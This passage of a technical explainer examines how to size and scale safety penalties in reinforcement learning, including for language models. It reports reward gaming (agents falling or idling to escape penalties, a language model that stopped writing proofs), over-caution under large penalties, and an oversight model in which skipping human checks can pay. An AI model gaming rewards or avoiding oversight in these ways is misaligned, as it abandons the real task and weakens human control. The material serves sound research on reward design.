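They then varied the slip probability. With no slipping, a relatively small penalty kept failures to a minimum. At a slip probability of 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty and a longer, more cautious path, but it still fell into the lava more often. The agent starts right beside the lava, so every policy carries some risk of falling in that no penalty can remove.

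In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and hitting one ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard agent and two agents with cost limits of zero earned high returns but crashed often. The agent that learned its own penalty crashed much less and earned a lower return. The test didn't include a standard agent with a larger fixed penalty, so the result may show only that a penalty of 1 was too small. The method also struggled in a version where the robot could pass through a hazard and carry on, a case its theory doesn't cover.

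In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) find a similar threshold for a different kind of risk. At each step in their model, an AI agent either acts alone or asks for a check, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. They share one reward, which falls by a small amount each time the agent asks or the human oversees, and by λ for each unsafe action. If λ is large enough, the best joint policy is safe and keeps the total penalty for asking and overseeing as low as possible.

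The theorem also assumes that every unsafe policy has at least some minimum probability η of committing a violation. Suppose a question and a check together lower the reward by 0.2, and in one situation the agent proposes an unsafe action only once in a million times. Skipping them raises the reward by 0.2 but adds an expected penalty of one millionth of λ, so λ would have to exceed 200,000 to make checking worthwhile. The threshold rises in proportion to 1/η, so a designer who doesn't know the smallest risk in the system can't calculate the threshold. The published threshold also doesn't account for discounting, which shrinks the penalty for a late violation and so requires a still larger λ.

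The same arithmetic appears in the paper's experiments with language models that use software tools. In one task, an agent gives party guests access to a smart lock. Acting without a check carries an 80% risk of admitting the wrong people, with a penalty of 40, while asking and checking together reduce the reward by 6. If we ignore the chance that a check halts the task, any penalty above 7.5 makes the check worthwhile, and 40 is well above that. At a 10% risk, the expected penalty would be only 4, so the agent would do better to skip the check.

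### Exploration bonuses weaken a penalty

Some algorithms add a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy random. The bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a number called the temperature, α. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(value ÷ α), so every action has some chance of being chosen, not just the most valuable one.

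With the earlier penalties of 5 per trespass and 140 per collision, the delivery agent's safe route is worth 6 and the other two routes are worth 5 each.

| Temperature | Share of trips on the fast route | Collision penalty that brings the share below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 0% | 120 |
| 1 | 21% | 206 |
| 10 | 32% | 910 |

A penalty above the break-even point still makes the safe route the most likely choice, but the margin of 1 is too small to make the other routes unlikely. Massiani and colleagues prove more generally that, with an entropy bonus, no finite penalty removes unsafe actions completely, but a large enough penalty brings the probability of each one below any nonzero level the designer chooses. They also show that when the penalty is above a finite threshold, an agent that always takes its most likely action is safe. Engineers often deploy agents this way, so the remaining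 risk is mainly during training.

In their version of the cliff grid, the smallest penalty that made the most likely actions safe grew with the temperature, so any fixed penalty was too small at a high enough temperature. Designers can miss this because many implementations adjust the temperature automatically, which changes the effect of the penalty while its size stays the same.

The bonus also makes agents keep their distance from danger, so turning it off is not always best. An agent beside a cliff has fewer safe actions to choose from and so collects less of the bonus. In one experiment, a simulated pendulum earned reward for leaning towards 40° and a penalty of 90 for passing 90°. It could not hold the 40° position without eventually falling. At higher temperatures, the agent learned to balance closer to upright, and it withstood stronger random disturbances in tests even though it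 had trained without any.

With a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500 for unhealthy positions, higher temperatures again made the agent more robust, but it hopped more slowly. In some training runs, the robot learned to stand still and collect its reward for staying healthy. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour, but the robot was meant to hop.

### Penalties of different sizes in language models

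A penalty that looks tiny next to the task reward can be enough if complying is cheap. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to hold conversations in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. Another language model judged each conversation on nine skills and four kinds of safety violation:

reward = sum of nine skill scores, each from 0 to 1, − 0.1 × number of kinds of violation

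A perfect conversation earns 9, and committing all four kinds of violation subtracts only 0.4. Raising one skill by one point on its original scale of 0 to 6 adds about 0.17, more than a violation subtracts. Even so, removing the penalty raised the average violation rate after training from 0.13 to 0.43. The untrained model's rate was 0.38, so training on skill alone had not made the model safer.

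The penalty probably worked because the model gave up little other reward to avoid it. Three of the four violations are failures to address a crisis, abuse or trouble with daily functioning. A therapist can ask about a crisis without losing marks for skill, and may even gain some. The violation rates need some caution, because the same model produced both them and the training reward. Two clinicians who reviewed 20 conversations from the trained model put its rate at 0.20 rather than 0.13. Both still found it safer than the untrained model.

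At the other extreme, a very large penalty can make a model worse at both safety and the task. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried eight penalties from 5 to 50 on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model learned from about 27,000 labelled prompts rather than by reinforcement. Each prompt had two responses, with labels for which was more helpful and whether each was safe. The method still aims for the policy that would be best if the penalty, C, were subtracted from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe response.

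With small penalties, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upwards, both helpfulness and the share of harmless responses fell. The researchers attribute this to excessive caution, but caution alone would not make responses more harmful. Another possible reason is that the penalty, C, enters their training formula through an exponential. A large C makes some terms extremely large or close to zero, so the model learns from badly scaled updates.

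Nguyen and colleagues work around this by putting most of the penalty into the data. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the method swaps the labels, and if both responses are unsafe, it drops the pair. This has the same effect on the order of the responses as an enormous penalty, without a huge number in the formula. The value of 30 therefore applies to a model that already learns from corrected preferences, and it doesn't show how large a penalty should be in reinforcement learning. The sweep also covered only one small model.

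### Finding a workable size

The designer can start by estimating how much the agent gains from the violation. To do this, the designer scores two policies on the task reward alone, one that commits the violation and one that avoids it, and counts how often each commits it. The break-even penalty is the difference in reward divided by the difference in violation rates. If the system is predictable and violations soon follow the actions that cause them, the bound with γᴴ gives a second figure that doesn't depend on finding the policy that gains the most reward per violation.

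There is also an upper limit if the safe route isn't perfect. With collisions on 0.1% of safe trips, the limit is 6,000, beyond which the delivery agent stays in the depot. If the trespass penalty rules out the shortcut, a sweep that multiplies the collision penalty by ten each time gives:

| Collision penalty | Fast route | Safe route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.95 | 6.00 | Fast route |
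| 10 | 11.5 | 5.99 | Fast route |
| 100 | 7 | 5.9 | Fast route |
| 1,000 | −38 | 5 | Safe route |
| 10,000 | −488 | −4 | Depot |

The agent takes the safe route at any penalty between about 122 and 6,000. A designer can start by testing penalties a factor of ten apart, because the workable range is often wider than that, and then try finer steps around the best result. The comparison agents in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* had penalties of 1 and 1,000. A designer who tested only those two values on this task would learn that the agent's behavior changes somewhere between them, but not where.

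The range of workable penalties shrinks as the fast route becomes safer. When the fast route's collision risk is 1%, the range runs from about 667 to 6,000. At 0.3%, it runs from 3,000 to 6,000, and a sweep over powers of ten would miss it by jumping from 1,000 to 10,000. At 0.2%, no penalty works, because the agent earns 6,000 per collision on either route before penalties. A penalty can make the agent choose the safe route only if that route earns more per collision than the fast one.

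At that point, raising the reward for delivering will help, but raising the penalty further won't. Adding a bonus of 10 for delivering by either route lifts the upper limit from 6,000 to 16,000 and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Doubling all the task rewards doubles both limits, so it doesn't reopen a range that has closed.

During the sweep, the designer needs to track a measure of activity, such as completed deliveries per day, along with the return and the violation rate, because an agent can improve the last two by doing nothing. An agent that crashes constantly may start with an average return of −60. If it learns to stay in the depot, its return rises to 0 and its collisions stop, but a count of deliveries would immediately show that it makes none. The language model in Li and Shi's experiments avoided its penalties in the same way when it stopped writing proofs, which a count of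 completed proofs would also have shown immediately.

Each setting also needs several training runs, since one run can fail by chance. If violations continue at a penalty well above break-even, the designer can extend one of those runs before raising the penalty again. If the agent then improves, it needed more experience of the violation, which a larger penalty would have made noisier.

### Whether to change the penalty during training

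The reason to start with a low penalty is that an untrained agent can't avoid violations. Suppose a new delivery agent collides on half of its trips, whichever route it takes. No penalty can favour the safe route, because both routes are equally dangerous, and any penalty above 24 makes staying at the depot the best choice. The agent then never gets the practice that would make it safer. With a penalty below 24, it keeps driving and learning. Once its collision rate falls to 5% on the fast route and close to zero on the safe one, the designer can raise the penalty to 140, and then to 700 when the fast route's rate reaches 1%.

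*SoloParkour* used this logic for its soft constraints, which tighten as the robot learns. The penalties in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* and *ROSARL* also change during training, but they do so because the agent discovers only gradually how much reward is at stake. An automatically adjusted λ changes according to an allowed violation rate rather than the agent's skill.

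Changing the penalty during training makes learning harder, because the agent's value estimates reflect the old penalty for some time after each change. Algorithms that learn from stored experience will also reuse rewards calculated with the old penalty, unless the designer stores the task reward and the cost separately and recombines them using the current penalty. Returns from different stages are no longer comparable, so a fall in return may reflect worse behaviour or just a higher penalty. Worse, a low penalty early on teaches the agent to drive fast, and on real hardware it keeps having collisions until it unlearns this.

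Tying the penalty schedule to skill is also difficult because an agent that has switched to the safe route produces almost no data on how well it would now drive the fast one. Its collision risk on the fast route might fall from 5% to 1% without the designer noticing until an exploratory trip goes well and the agent switches back. The designer has to test the fast route separately in simulation, or set the penalty high enough to keep the agent on the safe route even at the lowest risk it could plausibly reach.

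It is unclear whether a fixed or a changing penalty is better. In the lava grid, the changing penalty gave a good balance, but a well-chosen fixed penalty might too, and the researchers do not claim to have beaten the best fixed penalty they tried. A fixed penalty is easier to interpret and reproduce, so it makes sense to try one first and use a schedule only if the agent stops acting before it has learned the task. With a schedule, training should continue at the final penalty until the agent's behaviour stops changing. Otherwise, the deployed policy may still reflect a penalty that the designer has already judged too small.

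## Clipping and normalising rewards that contain penalties

Training software often limits or rescales rewards before the agent learns from them. A limit that doesn't change ordinary rewards can remove most of a large penalty. The designer may not notice, because the reward function still contains the full penalty.

Suppose the delivery agent loses 5 for each trespass and 140 for each collision, and the software clips the total for each trip to between −10 and 10. A fast trip with a collision then counts as −10 instead of 12 − 140 = −128, and a fast trip without one counts as 10 instead of 12. With a 5% chance of collision, the fast route is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.0, while the safe route and the shortcut are still worth 6 and 5. Clipping therefore makes the agent switch from the safe route to the fast one. A larger collision penalty won't reverse this, because every penalty of 22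 or more gives the same −10.

Other ranges give other results, and not in an order that a designer would guess.

| Clipping range | Safe route | Shortcut | Fast route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Safe route or shortcut |
| −6 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | Safe route |
| −10 to 10 | 6 | 5 | 9.0 | Fast route |
| −50 to 50 | 6 | 5 | 8.9 | Fast route |
| −150 to 150 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Safe route |

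Clipping rewards to ±6 works only because it happens to halve the reward for a clean fast trip as well. At ±1, the safe route and trespassing get the same reward, so the agent can't learn to prefer one over the other. With wide ranges, the agent takes the fast route until the lower limit falls below −108, the score of a trip with a collision at the break-even penalty of 120.

Clipping does no harm if the penalties fit within its limits. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) clips a legged robot's reward at each step to between −50 and 50. A fall subtracts 4, so the robot learns from the whole penalty and the clip affects only extreme values.

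Some designers cap the penalties rather than the total reward. In *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of competition entries for controlling a simulated skeleton, one entry penalised faults such as straight knees and crossed legs but capped the sum of these penalties at −9. Once the penalties reached the cap, further faults did not reduce the reward.

Dividing every reward by the same number avoids these problems. If the designer divides by 128, every trip scores between −1 and 1 and the routes keep their ranking. But the safe route is then worth 0.047 and the shortcut 0.039, and a network may take a long time to learn such a small difference.

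### Clipping the policy update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, includes a different kind of clipping, which removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, often 20%. Suppose an agent took the fast route half the time and the results were worse than expected. In that round of training, reducing the route's probability below 40% brings no further improvement in PPO's objective, whether the collision penalty was 140 or 1,400.

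The agent then collects new experience, and the action's probability can fall another 20%. This clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but it doesn't alter the reward or which route is best. Reward clipping is a separate setting, and *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) trained PPO agents both with and without it. A designer who reads "clip 0.2" in a configuration file still has to find out whether the software clips rewards.

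### What clipping did to Atari agents

The best-known case of reward clipping comes from the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, because scores differed too much between its seven games to use one learning rate for all of them. Across the 57 games that later work used, the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

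Large rewards produce large updates to the network. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, calculate that doubling the numbers a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. A learning rate that suits one game can therefore be far too high for another with larger rewards.

The DQN researchers acknowledged that clipping kept their agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but the agent received a reward of 1, the same as for a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it gets rewards instead of their sum.

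Pop-Art, an alternative to clipping, keeps the original rewards and rescales the network's learning targets using a running mean and spread. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its existing predictions stay the same. Researchers trained an improved DQN on 57 games with clipping, with Pop-Art, and with neither. With neither, the typical size of an update varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Pop-Art reduced that factor to less than a hundred.

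The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%. But its behaviour in individual games was often quite different. In Ms. Pac-Man, it hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it went straight for the mothership, which brings many points and ends the level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame discounting, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

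Restoring the original rewards doesn't always raise the score. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit many Atari games. It would rarely work for a reward with safety penalties, because one collision should outweigh many deliveries.

Switching clipping off can also stop an agent from learning. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play all 57 Atari games. The standard agent reached a median of about 60% of human performance with clipping and close to 0% without it. With Pop-Art, the agent reached 110% with clipping and 101% without it. Clipping remains common in Atari research. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports the unclipped scores.

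### Two less visible ways to lose a penalty

DQN also clipped its prediction errors to ±1, which can make an agent underestimate a rare penalty even if the rewards are left unchanged. Suppose the delivery agent predicts a value v for the fast route and corrects it after each trip. On 95% of trips, the prediction is too low by 12 − v. On the other 5%, it is far too high, but clipping reduces the error to 1. The corrections balance when 0.95 × (12 − v) = 0.05, so v settles at about 11.95, although the true value is 5.

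Another method compresses large values instead of cutting them off. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression outperformed Pop-Art on Atari and became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards there. Compression keeps large and small outcomes distinct, but it can still change which choice is best when outcomes are random. If the designer takes the square root of each trip's total and keeps its sign, the safe route scores √6 = 2.45. The fast route scores higher, averaging 0.95 × √12 − 0.05 × √128 = 2.73. Compression shrinks the total for a trip with a collision from −128 to about −11, and at one trip in twenty that is too small a penalty to make the safe route better.

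### When ending the episode pays

Penalties can give a walking robot an incentive to fall over, because a fall that ends the episode also stops further penalties. Designers typically reward these robots for following a commanded speed and subtract penalties for jerky movement, high motor torque and collisions. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) adds up nine weighted terms of this kind and ends the episode if the robot's body hits the ground.

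An untrained robot jerks and stumbles, so its penalties can easily exceed its reward. Suppose its net reward averages −0.1 per step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If it continues indefinitely, its expected return is −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −10. Falling ends the episode and stops these losses, so if the penalty for falling is less than 10, the robot gets a higher return by falling immediately.

A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, describes what this might look like. The reward started very low and rose to around zero, while episodes shortened to almost nothing. The robot kicked wildly, touched the ground and had to start again. A fault in the robot model could produce the same behaviour, so the post is only an illustration.

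A common fix, also used in *SoloParkour*, is a floor at zero. Rudin and colleagues don't mention a floor in their paper, but LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework based on their published code, includes one. According to LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the software adds up the reward terms and replaces a negative total with zero if the option "only_positive_rewards" is on. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* turns this option on by default, so someone who adds a safety penalty to the framework may be using a floor without having chosen it.

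If each step's reward has a floor of zero, a robot can't gain by ending the episode early, because the remaining rewards are never negative. But an untrained robot whose every step would fall below zero gets 0 for all of them, so it gets no information about which steps were worse. For the delivery agent, a floor of zero on each trip's total means that a trip with a collision scores 0, so the agent takes the fast route whatever the collision penalty is, as it did with a safety factor of 0.

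A penalty for falling can disappear in the same way. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), each step's reward for a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, has a floor at zero. The robot also loses its bonus for staying healthy on the step where it fails, so that step is worth 0 and the robot loses only future reward by failing. The paper's Ant robot still receives its bonus of 1 on the failing step, minus small deductions for effort and contact. A designer who wants both a floor and a penalty for falling can keep the penalty by subtracting it after applying the floor.

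### Softer alternatives to a floor

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025) multiply the total reward by 0.25 when it is negative and leave it unchanged when it is positive. They wanted to stop penalties from dominating, so that the robot would keep trying to follow the commanded speed. Worse time steps still get lower rewards, but the total can be negative, so the robot may still gain by ending the episode. The penalty for ending the episode that would prevent this is a quarter of what it would be without the scaling. The trained robot climbed real steps of up to 17.5 cm without failing, but the researchers didn't test it without the scaling, so the scaling's contribution is unknown.

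Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, use an exponential:

reward = sum of positive terms × exp(0.2 × sum of negative terms)

The exponential of a negative number lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying the reward by it makes the reward smaller. If the robot's body tilts by 30°, for example, the tilt term alone lowers the reward by about 15%. Ji and colleagues chose this form to keep the reward positive and so discourage the robot from ending the episode early.

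The table compares the options for a step that earns 3 for the task.

| Total penalty | Plain subtraction | Floor at zero | Negative totals × 0.25 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.01 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 1.35 |
| 8 | −5 | 0 | −1.25 | 0.61 |
| 16 | −13 | 0 | −3.25 | 0.12 |

The exponential always gives a worse step a lower value than a better one, though the differences become very small. Like any safety factor, it can't remove more than the step's task reward. Ji and colleagues therefore add a separate penalty of 10, outside the exponential, when any part of the robot except its knees and feet touches the ground.

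Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, use the same exponential form for a robot that can switch between gaits. They worried that the robot might abandon the task or end the episode early if penalties overwhelmed the task reward. Their formula multiplies the penalties by 0.02 inside the exponential. With the weights they list, a collision of the thigh or calf adds −0.02 to the penalties, so it would lower the reward by only 0.04%. That is too little to matter, and the formula may be meant to divide by 0.02, in which case the collision would lower the reward by 63%. Anyone who copies an exponential penalty should first calculate how much a typical violation would lower the reward.

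### How group normalisation changes the size of a penalty

Group normalisation, which scores a language model's attempts at a prompt against their average, often also divides by the group's spread:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. A success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a violation subtracts λ. If all four succeed but the last one commits a violation, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. The average is 1 − λ/4 and the standard deviation is λ/2, so λ cancels out. The three safe attempts score 0.5 and the unsafe one −1.5, whether λ is 0.01 or 100. (This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts.)

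The size of λ matters again when some attempts fail. Suppose the model produces one safe success, one unsafe success and two safe failures, with rewards of 1, 1 − λ, 0 and 0.

| λ | Safe success | Unsafe success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.26 | −0.78 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.51 | −1.50 | 0.49 |

With λ = 0.5, the unsafe success has an above-average reward, so training makes it more likely despite the penalty. Its reward falls below average only if 1 − λ is less than (2 − λ)/4, which requires λ above 2/3. More generally, if all the failures are safe, λ must exceed the share of safe attempts that fail, which is two out of three here. On a hard task where 95% of safe attempts fail, λ must be above 0.95.

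λ also has an upper limit. If it is above 2, the group's average reward is negative, so failed attempts that avoid the violation score above average and training makes them more likely. At λ = 100, a safe success scores hardly better than a failure after normalisation, and the model learns almost nothing about how to do the task. The workable range of λ depends on the mix of attempts in each group, which changes as the model improves.

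A safety factor of 0 gives the same rewards here as λ = 1, with unsafe successes and failures both earning 0. The model therefore learns nothing from a group that contains only unsafe successes and failures. A λ of 1.5 would discourage the unsafe successes by giving them −0.5.

Some training methods discard groups of attempts that the model can't learn from. Li and Shi point out that one of these methods, DAPO, drops prompts on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If such a filter checks only for success, it also discards the group with three safe successes and one unsafe success, where the penalty would have given the model a clear signal.

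### Normalising the penalty separately

A large penalty weight λ leaves the task reward with little influence because the penalty and the task reward are normalised together, using one average and standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In its example, a group has two attempts, and each attempt can earn two rewards. If one attempt earns one reward and the other earns none, both methods give scores of 0.71 and −0.71. If one attempt earns both rewards and the other earns none, ordinary group normalisation still gives 0.71 and −0.71, but GDPO gives 1.41 and −1.41.

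The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the last step, normalising over the whole batch of prompts, keeps the scores from growing with the number of rewards. This step changes the size of the scores but not their sign, because the scores in each group already add up to zero.

For the group with one unsafe success and two failures, the calculation is:

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Each failure |
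|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Penalty score | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.37 | −0.63 | −0.37 |

These numbers are the same for every positive λ. The safe success is now well above the failures, even with a penalty that would have obscured the difference before.

In exchange, the designer can no longer use λ to control how much safety counts. To make it count for more, the designer has to multiply the penalty scores by a weight after normalising them. In this group, the weight has to be above 0.58 to discourage the unsafe success and below 1.73 to avoid encouraging the failures, so it still needs tuning.

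Separate normalisation also erases differences in severity between groups. If one attempt in a group of four trespasses and receives a penalty of 5, its normalised penalty score is −1.5. If one attempt in another group of four causes a collision and receives a penalty of 140, its score is also −1.5. Graded costs have the same problem, because an attempt that slightly exceeds a speed limit also scores −1.5 if the other three stay within it.

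When penalties are normalised within a group of attempts, a severe violation can give a mild one a positive score. Suppose two attempts are clean, one trespasses and one collides, with penalties of 0, 0, 5 and 140. The average penalty is 36.25, so the trespass is better than average and scores +0.45. Normalising each kind of violation separately prevents this, but the trespass and the collision then both score −1.5, and the designer has to weight the scores afterwards to restore the difference between 5 and 140.

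Most of the published evidence for the method comes from rewards other than safety penalties. *GDPO* reports that models calling tools got better at learning both correct formatting and correct answers. *APE* (2026) uses the method to improve prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information. Li and Shi normalise a safety penalty separately, but their experiments also changed other things.

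A simpler option is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group with three safe successes, the unsafe one then scores −0.75λ, so the penalty's effect is proportional to its size. The designer keeps control of severity, but large penalties can again cause very large updates, the problem that led the Atari researchers to clip rewards.

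## Weighting violations by severity

With penalties of 5 for a trespass and 140 for a collision, one collision lowers the delivery agent's return as much as 28 trespasses. This ratio matters whenever the agent can avoid one kind of violation only by risking the other. Suppose two routes have the same task reward, but the first always involves a trespass and the second carries some risk of a collision. The second route gives the agent a higher expected return as long as the probability of a collision is below 5/140, or about 3.6%.

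The break-even penalties of 4 and 120 don't reflect how bad each violation is, so their ratio isn't a sensible way to weigh a trespass against a collision. A designer who thinks a collision is a thousand times as bad as a trespass can still use penalties of 5 and 140 while the safe route is open, because the agent then commits neither violation. But if roadworks close the safe route and the agent still has to deliver, the shortcut and the fast route are both worth 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer trespassing to a 5% chance of hitting someone.

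Penalties unrelated to safety also trade off against safety penalties. If each second of delay subtracts 1, waiting for more than 140 seconds lowers the return more than a collision does. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe this failure in self-driving cars. A car whose path is blocked may crash into the obstacle instead of waiting, because the penalties for making no progress eventually add up to more than the collision penalty.

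### How a stricter rule can cause a worse violation

Suppose the collision penalty is 110, a little below its break-even point of 120, and the designer raises the trespass penalty from 3 to 5.

| Route | Value with a trespass penalty of 3 | Value with a trespass penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 7 | 5 |
| Fast route | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Before the change, the agent takes the shortcut, so it trespasses on every trip and never collides. Afterwards, it takes the fast route and collides on one trip in twenty. The collision penalty was always too low, but this had no effect while the shortcut was the better option.

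The designer can avoid this by raising the collision penalty first, or by raising both penalties by the same factor. Multiplying 3 and 110 by five-thirds gives 5 and about 183, which lowers the fast route's value to 2.8, so the agent takes the safe route. Scaling all penalties up together can never increase the best policy's weighted total of violations. It can make one kind of violation more common, but only if the others fall by more, as measured by their weights. The designer therefore needs to set the ratios between the penalties before scaling them.

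### Equal weights and estimated harm

The simplest choice is to give every violation the same penalty, as *TherapyGym* does when it subtracts 0.1 for each kind of safety failure. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many driving rewards use one fixed penalty for any collision, so a low-speed bump counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

They also criticise the common practice of adding up terms for safety, progress and comfort without weights, because it gives none of them priority. But terms without weights aren't equally important, since one that is typically around 100 still outweighs one that is typically around 1. How much of one term makes up for a loss in another then depends on the units the designer happened to use.

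A second approach is to make each penalty proportional to the estimated harm of the violation. In some driving rewards, the collision penalty depends on what the car hits, as in CARLA's infraction coefficients. The designer chooses the ratios, then scales all the penalties together until each is above its break-even point. The table compares equal penalties, the earlier pair of 5 and 140, and a pair in which the collision penalty is a thousand times the trespass penalty.

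| Trespass penalty | Collision penalty | Choice if the safe route is open | Choice if it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Fast route | Fast route |
| 140 | 140 | Safe route | Fast route |
| 5 | 140 | Safe route | Shortcut or fast route |
| 5 | 5,000 | Safe route | Shortcut |

If the safe route is closed, an agent penalized equally for trespassing and colliding takes the fast route, no matter how large the penalty is. This is because it would trespass on every shortcut trip but collide on only 5% of fast-route trips.

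A narrow penalty scale can't represent large differences in harm. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, had this problem with a planning program, which searches for the best sequence of actions instead of learning by trial and error. The penalties for their simulated car initially range from 1 to 3 points. Slight speeding adds 1 point, rolling through a stop sign adds 2, and failing to stop for people crossing the street adds 3. Failing to stop for pedestrians is therefore penalized the same as rolling through a stop sign while slightly speeding.

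The researchers chose the scale for illustration and would leave real values to experts in ethics and traffic regulation. For violations that could harm people, they raise the penalty to 50 points and reject any plan that includes such a violation. Rejecting these plans makes the exact penalty irrelevant, because the car can no longer trade these violations for anything else.

### Penalties that grow with impact speed

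Instead of asking experts to rate each kind of collision, a designer can measure how hard the impact was. Abouelazm and colleagues give this formula from an earlier driving reward:

penalty = x × (speed² + 0.5)

Here x scales the penalty, and speed is the car's own speed when it collides. With speed in metres per second, a collision at 2 m/s subtracts 4.5x from the reward and one at 10 m/s subtracts 100.5x. The 0.5 keeps a small penalty in place at very low speeds. Squaring the speed makes physical sense because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed.

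The formula also gives the agent a reason to brake when it can't avoid a collision. Slowing from 15 to 5 m/s before the impact cuts the penalty from 225.5x to 25.5x, whereas with a fixed penalty the agent gains nothing by slowing down.

The penalty also depends on the units. A speed of 10 m/s is 36 km/h, so entering it in km/h makes the penalty about thirteen times as large and changes its weight relative to every other violation. The car's own speed can also be a poor measure of severity. If two cars touch while both are travelling at 200 km/h in the same direction, the impact may be slight, but the formula gives a very large penalty. Hitting a pedestrian also produces the same penalty as hitting a concrete post at the same speed, although the harm is very different.

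Estimated damage would capture more of these differences, and some rewards use it. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a simulator can calculate damage, but that doing so on a real road is extremely difficult. A car can always measure its own speed, so speed is a practical substitute, though it measures harm less well.

### Ranked levels

Sometimes a designer can rank violations but can't say how much worse one is than another. Penalties can still express the ranking if the gaps between them are so wide that no possible number of minor violations adds up to a serious one. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) builds such a scale for agents that must reach a goal while avoiding certain regions. Each penalty is C_p times the one below it, where C_p is called the penalty multiplier. The last column assumes a penalty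 of 0.1 per ordinary step and a C_p of 20.

| Behaviour | Step penalty multiplied by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 1 | 0.1 |
| Entering an undesired region | C_p | 2 |
| Entering one of the worst regions | C_p² | 40 |
| Ending the episode in a wrong place | C_p² | 40 |
| Ending it in the worst kind of place | C_p³ | 800 |

For every pair of regions, the designer finds the shortest path that enters as few undesired regions as possible. C_p must exceed the length of the longest of these paths. If the longest takes 19 steps, an agent that avoids every undesired region loses at most 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 on the way, less than the 2 it would lose by entering one. Likewise, 19 steps through undesired regions subtract at most 38, less than the 40 for a single step into one of the worst. Leahy and colleagues interpret C_p as the number of steps the agent may go out of its way to avoid such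 a region.

A larger map needs a larger multiplier, although the violations on it are no worse. If the longest path takes almost 1,000 steps, C_p is 1,000 and the top penalty is 100 million. Leahy and colleagues say a smaller value is usually enough in practice and makes learning faster.

The penalties made it harder for the agents to settle on a policy, so the researchers added them only after the agents had learned to reach their goals. They tested the method in a grid, in a game where the agent sees only an image, and in a physics simulation. The paths they show come from the best policy in four training runs, so these results show that the method can work but not how reliably.

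The proof also assumes a deterministic environment, with no random outcomes. For example, suppose the delivery agent makes 30 trips a day and loses 5 for each trespass. A collision penalty of 151 exceeds the 150 it would lose by trespassing on every trip. But if a faster route has a 1% risk of collision, the average deduction is 1.51 per trip, so the agent prefers that risk to a single certain trespass.

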